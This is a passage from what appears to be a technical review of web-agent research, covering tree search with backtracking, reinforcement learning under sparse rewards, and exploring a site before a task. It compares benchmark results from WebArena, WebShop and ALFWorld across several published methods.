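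Backtracking cannot undo a sent message or a placed order. Before each action, WebOperator applies a simple rule that treats most buttons and the Enter key as potentially destructive and ordinary links as safe. Its search postpones the risky actions. After an action, it checks what the browser sent to the site. A request that only fetches data is usually harmless, but one that submits or deletes data has probably changed something, so WebOperator then discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page.

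Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance changed anything, so the rule often makes the agent needlessly cautious. The later check is more reliable, but it comes after the order has gone through. A shopping agent can do all its exploring before checkout and leave the purchase to a person. Ma and colleagues did much the same when they tried LASER on amazon.com, stopping the agent once it decided to buy.

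Dihan and colleagues measured what careful handling is worth by adding WebOperator's parts one at a time, using GPT-4o on 155 WebArena tasks.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 47.7% |
| With invalid actions filtered out | 53.5% |
| With several varied proposals per step | 54.8% |
| With basic tree search | 51.6% |
| With checks for destructive actions and saved return points | 51.6% |
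| With a better rule for choosing the next action | 58.7% |
| With replay in a second tab | 60.0% |

With basic tree search, the agent did slightly worse, solving five fewer tasks. The full system solved eight more tasks than the best version without a tree. After the tree was added, the largest single improvement came from the rule for choosing the next action based on risk, repetition and progress as well as estimated reward. Filtering out invalid actions helped almost as much and required no search. About 40% of the full system's successes on the whole benchmark involved at least one return to an earlier state, although some of those tasks might have been solvable without backtracking.

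### Does the gain survive an equal budget?

An agent with tree search makes many more model calls than one that follows a single path, so it might do better only because it gets more chances. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) criticises LATS and similar methods for assuming unlimited compute. A fairer test gives the single-path agent the same amount of compute to use on repeated attempts.

Koh and colleagues ran this test on their 200 VisualWebArena tasks. They sampled several complete trajectories and used the same value estimate to select the best one. With seven trajectories, the success rate rose from 24.5% to 30% and was levelling off. A tree search with $c = 5$ uses about as much compute as five trajectories and succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. Repeated sampling therefore accounts for most of the gain at that budget, and the tree search adds at least two points, or about four tasks.

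The larger search, with $c = 20$, reached 37.0%. Koh and colleagues did not test repeated sampling with a matching budget, but the levelling off suggests that it would have scored lower. *Agent Alpha* (2026) notes that separate attempts are inefficient partly because they share no information. An agent that starts over has to find the useful pages again, while a tree search can continue from them.

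LATS had a clearer advantage on HotPotQA. With GPT-3.5, the best of 250 ReAct attempts answered 42% of the questions, while LATS answered 63% with 50 trajectories and five proposals at each step. Zhou and colleagues treat these as comparable amounts of sampling. LATS used about 173,000 tokens for each question it solved. When they removed the model's own score from the value estimate, LATS fell to 37%, so the tree was of little use without a good way to choose between branches. On WebShop they matched only the number of trajectories. LATS still sampled several actions at each step and ReAct sampled one, so the three-task gain there may disappear if the total amount of sampling is matched.

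| Test | Simple alternative | Search | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, VisualWebArena | About 30%, best of several attempts | 32.0% | About equal |
| Zhou and colleagues, HotPotQA | 42%, best of 250 attempts | 63% | Comparable sampling |
| Zhou and colleagues, WebShop | 32.0%, best of 30 attempts | 38.0% | Search uses more |
| Zhang and colleagues, live sites with GPT-4o | 38.5%, one path | 32.8%, best-first | Same step limit |

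These gains may not carry over to live websites. In the last row, where every action counted toward the same limit, jumping to the highest-valued state did worse than staying on one path. Rollback reached 43.5% under the same limit, so the problem was how the agent decided to backtrack rather than backtracking itself.

Some ways of using extra compute are simpler than tree search. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had a model propose several actions at each step and took the most common one, without trying the others. On 165 WebArena tasks with the model gpt-oss-120b, ten proposals per step raised success from 38.8% to 43.2% and used nearly ten times as many tokens. Twenty gave no further improvement. The 4.4-point gain is similar to the one Koh and colleagues got from tree search on WebArena, although the models and agents differ too much for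 a direct comparison.

On live sites, voting made the agent worse. Success fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with twenty, probably because the votes split between different wordings of the same action. Success was 27.4% when the model instead compared five proposals and chose one. But this comparison sometimes did harm by overruling a choice the proposals already agreed on. Lee and colleagues therefore make the additional calls only where the proposals disagree. A tree search could save effort in the same way by branching only at uncertain steps.

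### Do stronger models still benefit?

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for backtracking to correct, but it also judges pages better, which should make search more effective. Results so far don't show which effect is larger. On VisualWebArena, best-first search added 9.1 points for Llama 3 70B and 7.5 for the stronger GPT-4o. On WebArena, GPT-4o gained more, 4.2 points against 2.5 for Llama 3 70B. Rollback helped GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini about equally, adding 5.0 and 5.3 points.

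The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-4o, from 2024. WebOperator used a later version of GPT-4o in a better-designed agent, and basic tree search no longer helped. A search method that improves an agent with a 15% success rate may not help one that already succeeds half the time, unless the search method improves too.

*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one of the newer designs, lets the model manage the search tree itself. The agent writes a short summary of every state it saves. The model reads all the summaries, picks a state without using a scoring formula, and writes an instruction for what to do there. It then continues with only the history of that path in its context, so rejected branches don't distract it.

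After reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model using TreeFlex answered 48.8% of 150 difficult research questions, compared with 41.5% for a trained ReAct agent with the same context limit. Its pass@8 was 66.0%, ten points higher than the ReAct agent's. TreeFlex also outperformed ReAct before training, both with this model and with a 30-billion-parameter one. These tests used small models and a fixed collection of documents. Reading a document doesn't change it, so returning to an earlier state only meant restoring text to the model's context. A web agent with a half-filled cart or an open form would also have to restore the site's state.

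## How can an agent learn when most attempts earn nothing?

Most tree-search agents have to search from scratch on every task because their underlying model doesn't change. Training could improve the model's own choices. But reinforcement learning needs some attempts to earn a reward, and an agent may fail a long web task dozens of times in a row.

### How quickly success disappears

Suppose a task needs $L$ right decisions in a row, and the agent makes each one correctly with probability $p$. If mistakes are independent of each other, then

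$$P(\text{success}) = p^L$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $L = 20$, an attempt succeeds about 1.2% of the time. A group of rollouts that all earn zero gives GRPO no training signal, and the chance of that in a group of eight is

$$(1 - 0.8^{20})^8 \approx 0.91$$

About 91% of groups therefore use up eight whole episodes and teach the model nothing.

| Chance of each right decision | Decisions needed | Attempts that succeed | Groups of eight with no success |
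|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 1.2% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12% | 35% |

A WebShop purchase can take as few as five actions, which is one reason ordinary reinforcement learning works fairly well there. Tasks on WebArena are often longer, and an attempt that almost succeeds earns no credit.

Real agents depart from the independence assumption in ways that can make learning easier or harder. An agent can often undo a wrong click, so it doesn't need every decision to be right. But an agent that misreads an instruction will probably misread it in all eight rollouts. If an agent always solved the same 1.2% of tasks and never solved any others, no group would contain both a success and a failure, and GRPO could not learn from any of them.

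In the last row of the table, a modest improvement in each decision makes success ten times as common. Researchers therefore usually train the model to imitate successful episodes before starting reinforcement learning. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) found this warm-up stage important when training web agents that were rewarded only for completing the task.

Another option is to change the tasks. In *WebRL*, an external model writes new training tasks similar to the ones the agent has failed. Qi and colleagues report that this raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 4.8% to 42.4% on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena.

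### GiGPO: comparing actions taken from the same page

GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same credit. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* addresses this with a method called GiGPO. Rollouts of the same task often pass through the same page, partly because agents loop, so GiGPO collects all the actions the agent took from that page and compares what followed each one.

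If the only reward $r$ arrives at the final step $T$, an action at step $t$ has the return

$$R_t = \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,T-t}\, r$$

where $\gamma_{\text{step}}$ is a discount factor, as in LaMer. The action's step-level advantage is this return minus the average return of all actions from the same page. (One version also divides by the standard deviation.) GiGPO combines the result with GRPO's advantage for the whole rollout.

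The paper's example is a results page that appears in two rollouts. In one rollout, the agent opens the second product, finds it unsuitable, returns to the list, then buys the first product and earns a reward of 1. In the other, the agent goes to the next page and never finds the right product. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three choices compare as follows.

| Action from the results page | Return | Advantage |
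|---|---|---|
| Open the first product | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Open the second product | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Turn to the next page | 0 | −0.54 |

GiGPO ranks the two products sensibly, but it also penalizes the page turn for later mistakes. If the right product was on page two and the agent overlooked it, this pair of rollouts still makes the agent less likely to turn the page. More rollouts from the same page would correct this only if the agent turned the page and succeeded in some of them.

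With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO succeeded on 65.0% of WebShop tasks and GRPO on 56.8%. But GiGPO also needs some rollouts to succeed, because when every rollout in a group fails, all the returns and step-level advantages are zero.

### Returning to a promising page before exploring

An agent that makes each decision correctly 80% of the time gets the first ten decisions of a 20-decision task right about one time in nine. If its next attempt could start from there, its chance of success would be $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, instead of 1.2%.

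*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a family of algorithms for problems where rewards are rare or misleading. They keep an archive of the states they have reached, return to one of them and explore from there. A follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), attributes much failed exploration to two causes: algorithms lose the ability to return to states they have already visited, and they start exploring before they have returned to a promising one. Its version of Go-Explore matched or beat earlier algorithms on every Atari game known to be hard to explore.

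Feng, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks*, use a similar approach to train web agents. Their method is called SCOPE, and for each training task it works like this:

1. The agent attempts the task from the start.
2. A second language model divides the trajectory into short segments, such as "open the order page". It stores each segment that achieved its purpose as a skill and each one that didn't as a failure, even if the whole attempt earned nothing.
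3. Stored skills link the pages the agent has reached, like roads on a map. The second model chooses one of those pages as the frontier state for the next attempt. Its instructions are to prefer pages that look relevant to the goal, to avoid those it has already chosen often, and not to choose a page only because it is furthest along.
4. The agent replays the skills that lead to that page. It identifies buttons by name and not by position, so that the replay still works if the layout has shifted.
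5. At the frontier state, the agent tries a new action with the help of the failures recorded there, then continues on its own to the end of the episode.
6. After several rounds of steps 2 to 5, the model trains on the complete trajectories that succeeded.

In one version of step 5, the second model picks the new action; in the other, the agent picks it after reading a summary of the earlier failures. The final training prompt omits that summary, so the agent learns to choose the better action without it.

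#### The order list

One of the paper's examples is a WebArena shopping task that requires information from old orders. In the first attempt, the agent went from the front page to the order list and paged through it. It also opened the contact page by mistake. In the second and third attempts, it went straight to the orders but got stuck paging through them again. In the fourth, it discovered a setting that shows more orders per page but didn't find the answer. In the fifth, it replayed the steps for opening the list and changing the setting, then completed the task.

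The agent probably would not have done all of this in a single attempt. But the record of failures didn't help right away, since the agent repeated the same fruitless paging twice. This example is also only one success, which Feng and colleagues chose to illustrate the method.

#### When does returning pay off?

Feng and colleagues support the design with a simplified calculation in which each attempt adds at most one right decision to the furthest progress so far. Let $\delta_k$ be the chance of returning to a page from which the $k$th decision is possible. The expected number of attempts is then

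$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} \frac{1}{p\,\delta_k}$$

If the method always picks a useful page to return to, $\delta_k = 1$ and a 20-decision task takes 25 attempts on average, compared with about 87 when every attempt starts from the beginning. If it picks at random among $k$ candidate pages at depth $k$, $\delta_k = 1/k$ and the task takes about 263 attempts, three times as many as starting over. A 40-decision task takes about 1,000 attempts with random picking, compared with about 7,500 when starting over. Returning therefore takes fewer attempts when the task is very long or the method chooses pages well.

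SCOPE's experiments used only four or five returns per task, so this calculation is a rough guide to them. It underestimates the value of each return because the agent can make many right decisions after the frontier state.

### How much did SCOPE improve results?

The main comparison is with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which the agent attempts each training task several times from the start and is trained to imitate the successful attempts. SCOPE and RFT used the same number of attempts. The table shows the strongest alternative in each setting and the version of SCOPE in which the agent picks its own new action.

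| Benchmark | Base model | Strongest alternative | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% (WebRL) | 54.3% |
| WebArena-Lite | Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5% (RFT) | 40.2% |
| WebShop | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% (GRPO) | 85.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.8% (GRPO) | 84.6% |

SCOPE's Llama agent scored 8.5 points higher than WebRL, but it started from the model that WebRL had already trained. The result shows that SCOPE can improve a WebRL agent, but not which method is better from the same starting point. The comparison covers 134 tasks on four sites (WebRL's own 42.4% result covered five), so the gap is about 11 tasks, from a single training run. The smaller Qwen agent did not start from WebRL, and it beat RFT by about five tasks.

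The WebShop results are more reliable because they come from 500 test tasks. SCOPE solved 19 more tasks than GRPO when both used the Qwen model, and 45 more when both used Llama.

During training, SCOPE also gave the second model details of the correct outcome that a real user could not provide, such as the target web address in WebArena or the requirements for the target product in WebShop. When Feng and colleagues removed this information on WebArena-Lite, the score for the version in which the second model picks the new action fell only from 53.6% to 52.7%. They did not report the same test on WebShop, where knowing the hidden requirements could help more. SCOPE still needs a signal from the benchmark showing whether each attempt succeeded.

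#### Which parts matter, and what do they cost?

Feng and colleagues tested simpler versions of SCOPE that cut trajectories into fixed two-step pieces, always returned to the page at the end of the longest chain of skills, or removed the guidance from earlier failures. Each change lowered the success rate. Making all three changes reduces the method to RFT, which did worse still. The source of the new action made little difference, with the two versions within two tasks of each other on WebArena-Lite with either model.

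For data collection on WebShop, SCOPE with the Qwen model made about 109,000 model calls, compared with 169,000 for RFT and roughly 242,000 for GRPO. On WebArena-Lite, the totals for SCOPE and RFT were within 5% of each other. But these totals include calls to models of different sizes. Nearly a fifth of SCOPE's calls on WebArena-Lite were for managing skills and failures, which DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model than the agent, did by default. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did about as well in that role, so the method doesn't require a large one.

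#### Does the trained agent explore better?

During training, SCOPE found more successful trajectories than repeated attempts from the start did with the same number of rollouts. Its advantage was clearest on tasks that needed many steps.

It's less clear whether the trained agent explores better, because it attempts test tasks without stored skills or replays. The replayed part of each training episode also contains only successful steps, like the forward-only examples that LASER's designers criticised. The SCOPE paper doesn't report how often its trained agents turn pages, go back or revise a query.

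In a later test on six live websites, SCOPE's success rate averaged 38.7% over three runs, compared with 34.8% for RFT, and its pass@3 was 60.2%, compared with 51.7%. The larger gain in pass@3 is some indirect evidence that SCOPE made more tasks solvable and didn't just make the agent more reliable on tasks it could already do. SCOPE's success rate also varied more between runs than RFT's, which could reflect more varied attempts or instability on changing websites.

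### Learning from an expert's failed attempts

A weak agent can also start from partway through another agent's attempt. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, used WebShop trajectories from GPT-4, which succeeded on about 35% of the training tasks. A Llama 3 8B model trained with RFT learned to solve some of the tasks GPT-4 had failed, but about half of them remained unsolved.

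GPT-4's failed attempts at the unsolved tasks included some useful steps. For example, GPT-4 would turn to the next page when nothing on the first one fitted, then fail for another reason. The smaller agent tended to buy something from the first page.

Their method, called EEF, finds the useful steps by restarting the smaller agent from several points along the expert's trajectory. Suppose the expert took 12 actions and the agent restarts after every second one:

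- The agent fails from the start but succeeds after the expert's first two actions. Those actions helped, so the agent trains on them and on its own successful ending.
- The agent fails when it starts after action 4. Actions 3 and 4 probably did harm, so it doesn't train on them.
- The agent succeeds again after action 6. Actions 5 and 6 therefore show how to recover from the earlier mistake, and the agent trains on them too.

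This gives the agent the examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack. It requires an environment that researchers can set to any earlier state.

On WebShop, EEF succeeded on 58.4% of tasks, compared with 53.6% for RFT with the same number of attempts per task. Adding trajectories from the weaker GPT-3.5 raised EEF's success rate to 62.0%, though that version also used nearly twice as many attempts.

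Lan and colleagues also recorded how often agents used the "next page" and "back to search" buttons. For each button, the table shows the share of all test tasks in which the agent used it, and the share in which the agent used it and solved the task.

| Agent | Tried next page | Solved with it | Tried back to search | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.8% | 2.8% | 14.0% | 2.8% |
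| RFT, six attempts per task | 9.2% | 4.0% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| EEF with GPT-4's trajectories | 13.2% | 6.8% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| EEF with both experts' trajectories | 13.2% | 9.2% | 14.0% | 9.6% |

GPT-4 turned pages the most but solved only a sixth of the tasks in which it did so. The best EEF agent turned pages less often than GPT-4 but solved about 70% of the tasks in which it turned them. It also explored more than RFT and got better results from exploring, which is some of the clearest evidence that training can improve exploration on WebShop. Still, the agent might have solved some of these tasks without the extra clicks.

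Paging also mattered more here than in the original WebShop. In the episodes printed in the paper, each query returned 15 products, three to a page, so an agent that stayed on the first page saw only three of them.

One of these episodes shows how revisiting a page can help. The task was to buy a red gaming chair for less than 140 dollars. The EEF agent opened the first chair and found that it didn't come in red. It went back, entered the same query and got the same results. It then opened the second chair, selected red and earned the full reward.

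### A penalty for seeing the same page twice

SCOPE and EEF look for hidden successes in failed attempts. Another possibility is to reward something other than success. Dupty and colleagues subtract a small amount from the reward whenever an action brings up text the agent has already seen in the same episode.

The program keeps a list of all the observations so far. After each action, it checks whether the new text exactly matches one on the list. If it does, the agent loses a fixed amount $\kappa$. Otherwise, the program adds the text to the list and leaves the reward alone:

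$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \begin{cases} \kappa & \text{if } o_{t+1} \in \{o_1, \dots, o_t\} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An episode with $N$ observations, of which $U$ are different from each other, therefore has a total penalty of

$$\kappa\,(N - U)$$

Among episodes of the same length, the one in which the agent sees the most different pages receives the smallest penalty. Dupty and colleagues chose this penalty over a bonus for visiting new pages because a bonus might encourage the agent to wander through irrelevant ones.

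They set $\kappa$ to 1/40 of the reward for success. The looping shopper in the earlier sneaker example took 20 actions and saw only five different pages, including the search page where it started. If its last ten actions also led to pages it had already seen, 16 of its 21 observations were duplicates and it would lose 0.4. The shopper that found the right sneakers returned to the results once, so it would lose 0.025 from its reward of 1.

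Two failed rollouts can now have different rewards, so the agent can learn even if no rollout reaches the goal. The penalty also applies to the step that caused it, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of its 20 actions were pointless.

However, the penalty doesn't discourage stopping early. An agent that buys the first product it opens never sees a page twice, so it avoids the penalty, while one that goes back to compare another product is penalized each time, as the buyer of the red chair would have been. At 1/40 per duplicate, one return is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. A penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, and 1/100 did no better than the baseline.

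#### Did fewer repeated pages cause the WebShop gain?

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the agent trained with the penalty succeeded on 78.3% of WebShop tasks. Dupty and colleagues compare this with the 65.0% reported in the GiGPO paper. They trained their own agent for 300 steps, but the GiGPO agent may have trained for a different number of steps.

The two agents also learned with different algorithms. Dupty and colleagues used PPO, an older method that trains a second model to predict the reward. The quoted result for PPO without a penalty is 51.5%, but the paper has no WebShop result for a PPO agent trained for 300 steps without the penalty, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

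If the penalty works by reducing repetition, the trained agent should repeat itself much less. Dupty and colleagues ran GiGPO themselves for this comparison. They counted a step as repetitive if either the action or the resulting observation had occurred before.

| Environment | Repetitive steps, GiGPO | Repetitive steps, with penalty | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 45.31% | 11.53% | 32.3 steps, down to 22.0 |
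| WebShop | 43.25% | 40.83% | 5.5 steps, down to 5.2 |

On WebShop, repetition fell by only 2.4 percentage points while success rose by 13 points. Both agents still averaged about two repetitive steps per episode.

Some of those steps may not have been loops. If the text of a product page stays the same when the agent selects a size or colour, every such click counts as a repeat. The agent has to make these clicks to earn the full reward, so repetition could never fall to zero. The paper doesn't say whether selecting an option changes the page text, but it says that WebShop ignores clicks on buttons that aren't on the page and returns the same text, so those clicks also count as repeats.

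Other training methods have reached similar success rates without penalising repetition. Yuan and colleagues report that two methods, HGPO and GEPO, succeed on 78.1% and 80.6% of WebShop tasks with the same base model. GEPO builds a map of the pages visited in a batch of rollouts and gives more credit to actions that lead to pages on many of the routes. So a score of about 78% does not by itself show that an agent explores better.

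#### The controlled test on ALFWorld

The evidence is better in ALFWorld, where Dupty and colleagues trained two PPO agents with the same settings and random seed, one with the penalty and one without. After 100 training steps, they tested both on the same 128 episodes.

| Measure, in familiar rooms | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Steps with a duplicate observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
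| Different locations visited per episode | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% |

The timing also supports the idea that exploration helped. By training step 50, the agent with the penalty had fewer duplicate observations than the agent without it (51.5% against 66.1%), but its success in training became higher only later. In rooms not used in training, its advantage in success was 18 points, about the same as in training.

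Each agent was trained only once, so a repeat with other random seeds would be useful. Another evaluation in the same paper showed a much smaller gap than the one between 45% and 12%. In that evaluation, a fully trained GiGPO agent had duplicate observations in 16.7% of its ALFWorld steps, compared with 8.7% for the agent trained with the penalty.

The penalty also has an unusually easy error to correct in ALFWorld, where every impossible command, such as trying to take an object that isn't there, produces the message "Nothing happens." Without the penalty, nearly half of the agent's steps early in training produced this message. Each repeat within an episode counts as a duplicate, so the agent is partly learning which commands are possible. A WebShop agent that searches once and opens a plausible but wrong product has no comparable habit for the penalty to correct.

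### Rewards the agent gives itself

The duplicate check detects pages the agent has already seen, but it doesn't measure whether a new page is useful. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Guide, a method in which the agent judges this itself. Before each action, the model writes a short assessment of the trajectory so far and labels the latest step positive, neutral or negative. The assessment goes into the prompt for the next action.

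During training, the labels also become rewards $g_t$ of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. The total reward for an episode is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_t g_t$$

Like the duplicate penalty, this can distinguish between rollouts that all failed. But an agent could exploit it by praising every step. WebShop episodes in these experiments could last 15 steps, so the agent could earn 1.5 without buying anything suitable, which is more than the reward of 1 for success.

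Wang and colleagues therefore changed the weight $\lambda$ during training. For the first 40 training steps, $\lambda$ was zero, so the assessments guided the agent's actions but the agent earned no reward for them. The weight then rose to 1, stayed there for 20 steps and fell back towards zero, so the last part of training depended on real success.

They tested this schedule on WebShop with the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

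| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.0% |
| Assessments in the prompt, no extra reward | 49.2% |
| Extra reward from the beginning | 39.7% |
| Extra reward from step 40, never reduced | 53.2% |
| Extra reward from step 40, later reduced | 56.3% |

Using the judge's labels as rewards from the beginning worked worse than never using them as rewards, so an immature judge evidently does harm. Most of the improvement over GRPO came from writing the assessments, which added 17 points. The extra reward added at most another 7, and with the larger Qwen3-4B it added less than one point, from 77.3% to 78.1%. Self-Guide is therefore only weak evidence that more frequent rewards solve the problem of sparse ones. Assessing progress seems to matter more, but the agent has to keep writing an assessment before every action, even after training.

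Wang and colleagues also tried the assessments on models not trained for these tasks and compared the mistakes in failed WebShop episodes. Without assessments, 69.1% of failures included a premature purchase, defined as buying without selecting any of the required options. With assessments, this fell to 21.6%, but the share of failures in which the agent entered the same query at least three times rose from 17.5% to 67.8%.

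The success rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.4% for the smallest model, and by about six points for the two larger ones. The assessments discouraged hasty purchases, but the models lacked the skill to find or recognise a better product, so they went back and searched again. The prompts in *HarnessX* that told agents to commit earlier may have caused the opposite shift. Wang and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for their trained agents, so it's unclear whether training stopped the repeated searches or whether they still cause many of the remaining failures.

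## Does exploring a site before the task help?

An agent can also explore a website before it receives a task. Some researchers turn this exploration into data for training the model. Others use it without changing the model: their agent explores at the time of use, writes down what it finds and reads those notes when the task arrives.

### Go-Browse: mapping a site to produce training data

Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Go-Browse*, treat a website as a graph. Each page address is a node, and the trajectories that lead from one page to another are the edges. Like Go-Explore, the method returns to places it has already reached and explores from there. It keeps a queue of pages it has discovered but not yet explored, beginning with the home page, and repeats these steps:

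1. Take a page from the queue.
2. Send agents to look around it and propose tasks. Some of the tasks are to reach neighbouring pages, and others are things a user might do on the page itself.
3. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each task up to three times while GPT-4o judges the results. Keep the task only if an attempt succeeds, and add any new page it led to to the queue.
4. Have two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, each attempt the remaining tasks four times, twice from the current page and twice from the home page.

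The check in step 3 matters because a language model will propose tasks that the site doesn't support. The check removed 403 tasks, which saved about 13% of the steps. In step 4, starting on the right page means a weak model doesn't have to find it, which helped most on pages far from the home page. Runs that start from the home page produce examples of the whole route.

Gandhi and Neubig explored 20 pages on each of five WebArena sites. This took about three weeks, cost $976 and produced 9,504 successful trajectories. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate those trajectories.

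| Model | Success rate on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on NNetNav data | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on Go-Browse data | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.4% |

In NNetNav, an earlier method, an agent explores a site in separate episodes, and a second model then labels each one with a task the agent could have been doing. Because every episode starts from scratch, the agent keeps finding the same easy-to-reach pages.

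The gain over the untrained model is clear, but the leads over NNetNav (about 24 tasks) and GPT-4o mini (about 20 tasks) could each be due to chance. Gandhi and Neubig's own significance tests give p-values of 0.094 and 0.108 respectively, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

It's also unclear how much returning to earlier pages contributed. In a smaller test, Gandhi and Neubig fixed the number of proposed tasks at 30 per site and varied how many pages the method returned to. With one starting page per site, the agents visited 183 different addresses across the five sites, and with 15 they visited 260. This is good evidence that returning widens coverage, but they did not train models on these smaller collections to test whether wider coverage raised the success rate. A third of the successful trajectories in the full collection also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the small model was learning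 from a much stronger agent as well as from better coverage of the sites.

Little of the benefit carried over to other websites. On the 300 live-site tasks of Online-Mind2Web, the Go-Browse model solved 16, the NNetNav model 12 and GPT-4o mini 28. The Go-Browse model nearly matched GPT-4o mini on sites that resemble those in WebArena, but on the rest it did worse than the NNetNav model. This is what we'd expect if Go-Browse had mostly taught the model to navigate particular kinds of site, although the counts are very small.

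### Exploring to find suitable practice tasks

*Self-Guided Hierarchical Exploration for Generalist Foundation Model Web Agents* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a training method that explores at three levels. Before training, an agent starts at the home page and follows a few promising links from each page, recording screenshots, page text and where each click leads. During training, a task generator uses this record to propose practice tasks, simplifying those the agent keeps failing and increasing the difficulty of those it always solves. Within each task, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search to try different actions, and the model then learns to prefer the successful branch where a successful and a failed attempt diverge.

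The researchers removed each level in turn and tested each resulting version on a selection of WebArena tasks. PAE, the baseline, also has models propose, attempt and judge tasks, but it doesn't adapt the tasks' difficulty.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| PAE | 22.7% | 31.5% |
| Full SAGE | 27.1% | 39.7% |
| SAGE without exploring the site first | 15.3% | 27.1% |
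| SAGE without adapting the tasks | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| SAGE without tree search and stepwise learning | 25.2% | 36.9% |

Exploring the site first added about 12 points, far more than either of the other levels. Without it, SAGE fell below the baseline, because a generator that has only the site's address and the agent's past attempts often proposes irrelevant or impossible tasks, and the agent wastes its training on them. So exploration helped by making the training tasks relevant and feasible. The experiment can't show whether knowing the site also helped the agent navigate it.

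The loss varied by site. The larger model dropped only from 42.3% to 40.3% on the map site, but from 43.7% to 24.1% on the forum. Perhaps a model can guess what people do with a map without looking, whereas a forum task needs the name of a real post or user. Yang and colleagues give no error bars, because repeating the training would have been too expensive.

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, also used an agent's exploration to write tasks. They invented 250 personas, such as a data scientist who likes hiking, and had an agent explore each of six WebArena sites as each persona. A model wrote two tasks from every exploration, and Gemini 3 Pro attempted all 3,000. Training on the 2,322 attempts that a judge accepted raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on 381 WebArena tasks from 31.0% to 41.5%.

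That is nearly double Go-Browse's 21.7%, but the untrained Qwen3.5-9B already scored well above the trained Go-Browse model. Go-Browse gained more over its starting model, 13.4 points against 10.5. The two also used different teachers and gave the agent different views of the page.

The trained model improved even more on WorkArena, a set of business-software tasks on a platform it had never seen, where success rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. Knowledge of the explored sites can't explain that gain, so the training must have taught more general skills, such as filling in forms. Those skills may also explain much of the gain on WebArena.

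This study also shows that a measure of exploration can be uninformative. Lù and Reddy count an exploration as successful if the agent takes at least ten steps and then writes an exact closing sentence, and they acknowledge that this does not assess quality. An agent could pass by clicking back and forth between two pages ten times and writing the required sentence, or fail after mapping the whole site because it worded the sentence differently. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher on this measure than Gemini 3 Pro (88.3% versus 87.3%), but it solved only 17% to 53% of the generated tasks, depending on the site, while Pro solved 69% to 85%.

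### Exploration Checkpoint Coverage

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, propose a more demanding measure for an agent that explores at the time of use. For each environment, they list $M$ checkpoints $c_1, \dots, c_M$, which are things a competent explorer should discover. Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, or ECC, is the share of them that the agent discovers in a trajectory $\tau$:

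$$\mathrm{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[c_i \in \tau]$ is 1 if the trajectory $\tau$ contains checkpoint $c_i$ and 0 otherwise. A checkpoint can be a place, an object or an action that works.

A hypothetical house with two rooms, five objects (a mug, a fridge, a drawer, a book and a lamp) and three actions to discover (opening the fridge, opening the drawer and switching on the lamp) has ten checkpoints. An agent enters the kitchen, examines the mug, the fridge and the drawer, and opens the fridge. It has covered one room, three objects and one action, so its ECC is 5/10. Opening the fridge again, no matter how many times, does not raise the score.

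A program reads the checkpoints from the simulator's internal state and checks them by matching text, so the measure needs no language-model judge. But it does need a simulator that can list all its contents. The program also filters this list for relevance, and in ALFWorld it keeps the objects that matter for tasks. A high score therefore means the agent found what the experimenters considered useful.

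### How well do models explore without a task?

Ye and colleagues tested models in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft. In ScienceWorld, an agent carries out school-level experiments, and in TextCraft, it gathers materials and works out crafting recipes. They gave each model up to 100 steps and told it to explore and write up what it learned, without giving it a task. A separate agent running on Qwen3-4B then attempted a task with those notes in its prompt. The table shows averages over the three simulators. The change in success is relative to the same agent without notes.

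| Model that explored | Coverage | Change in success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on task reward | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
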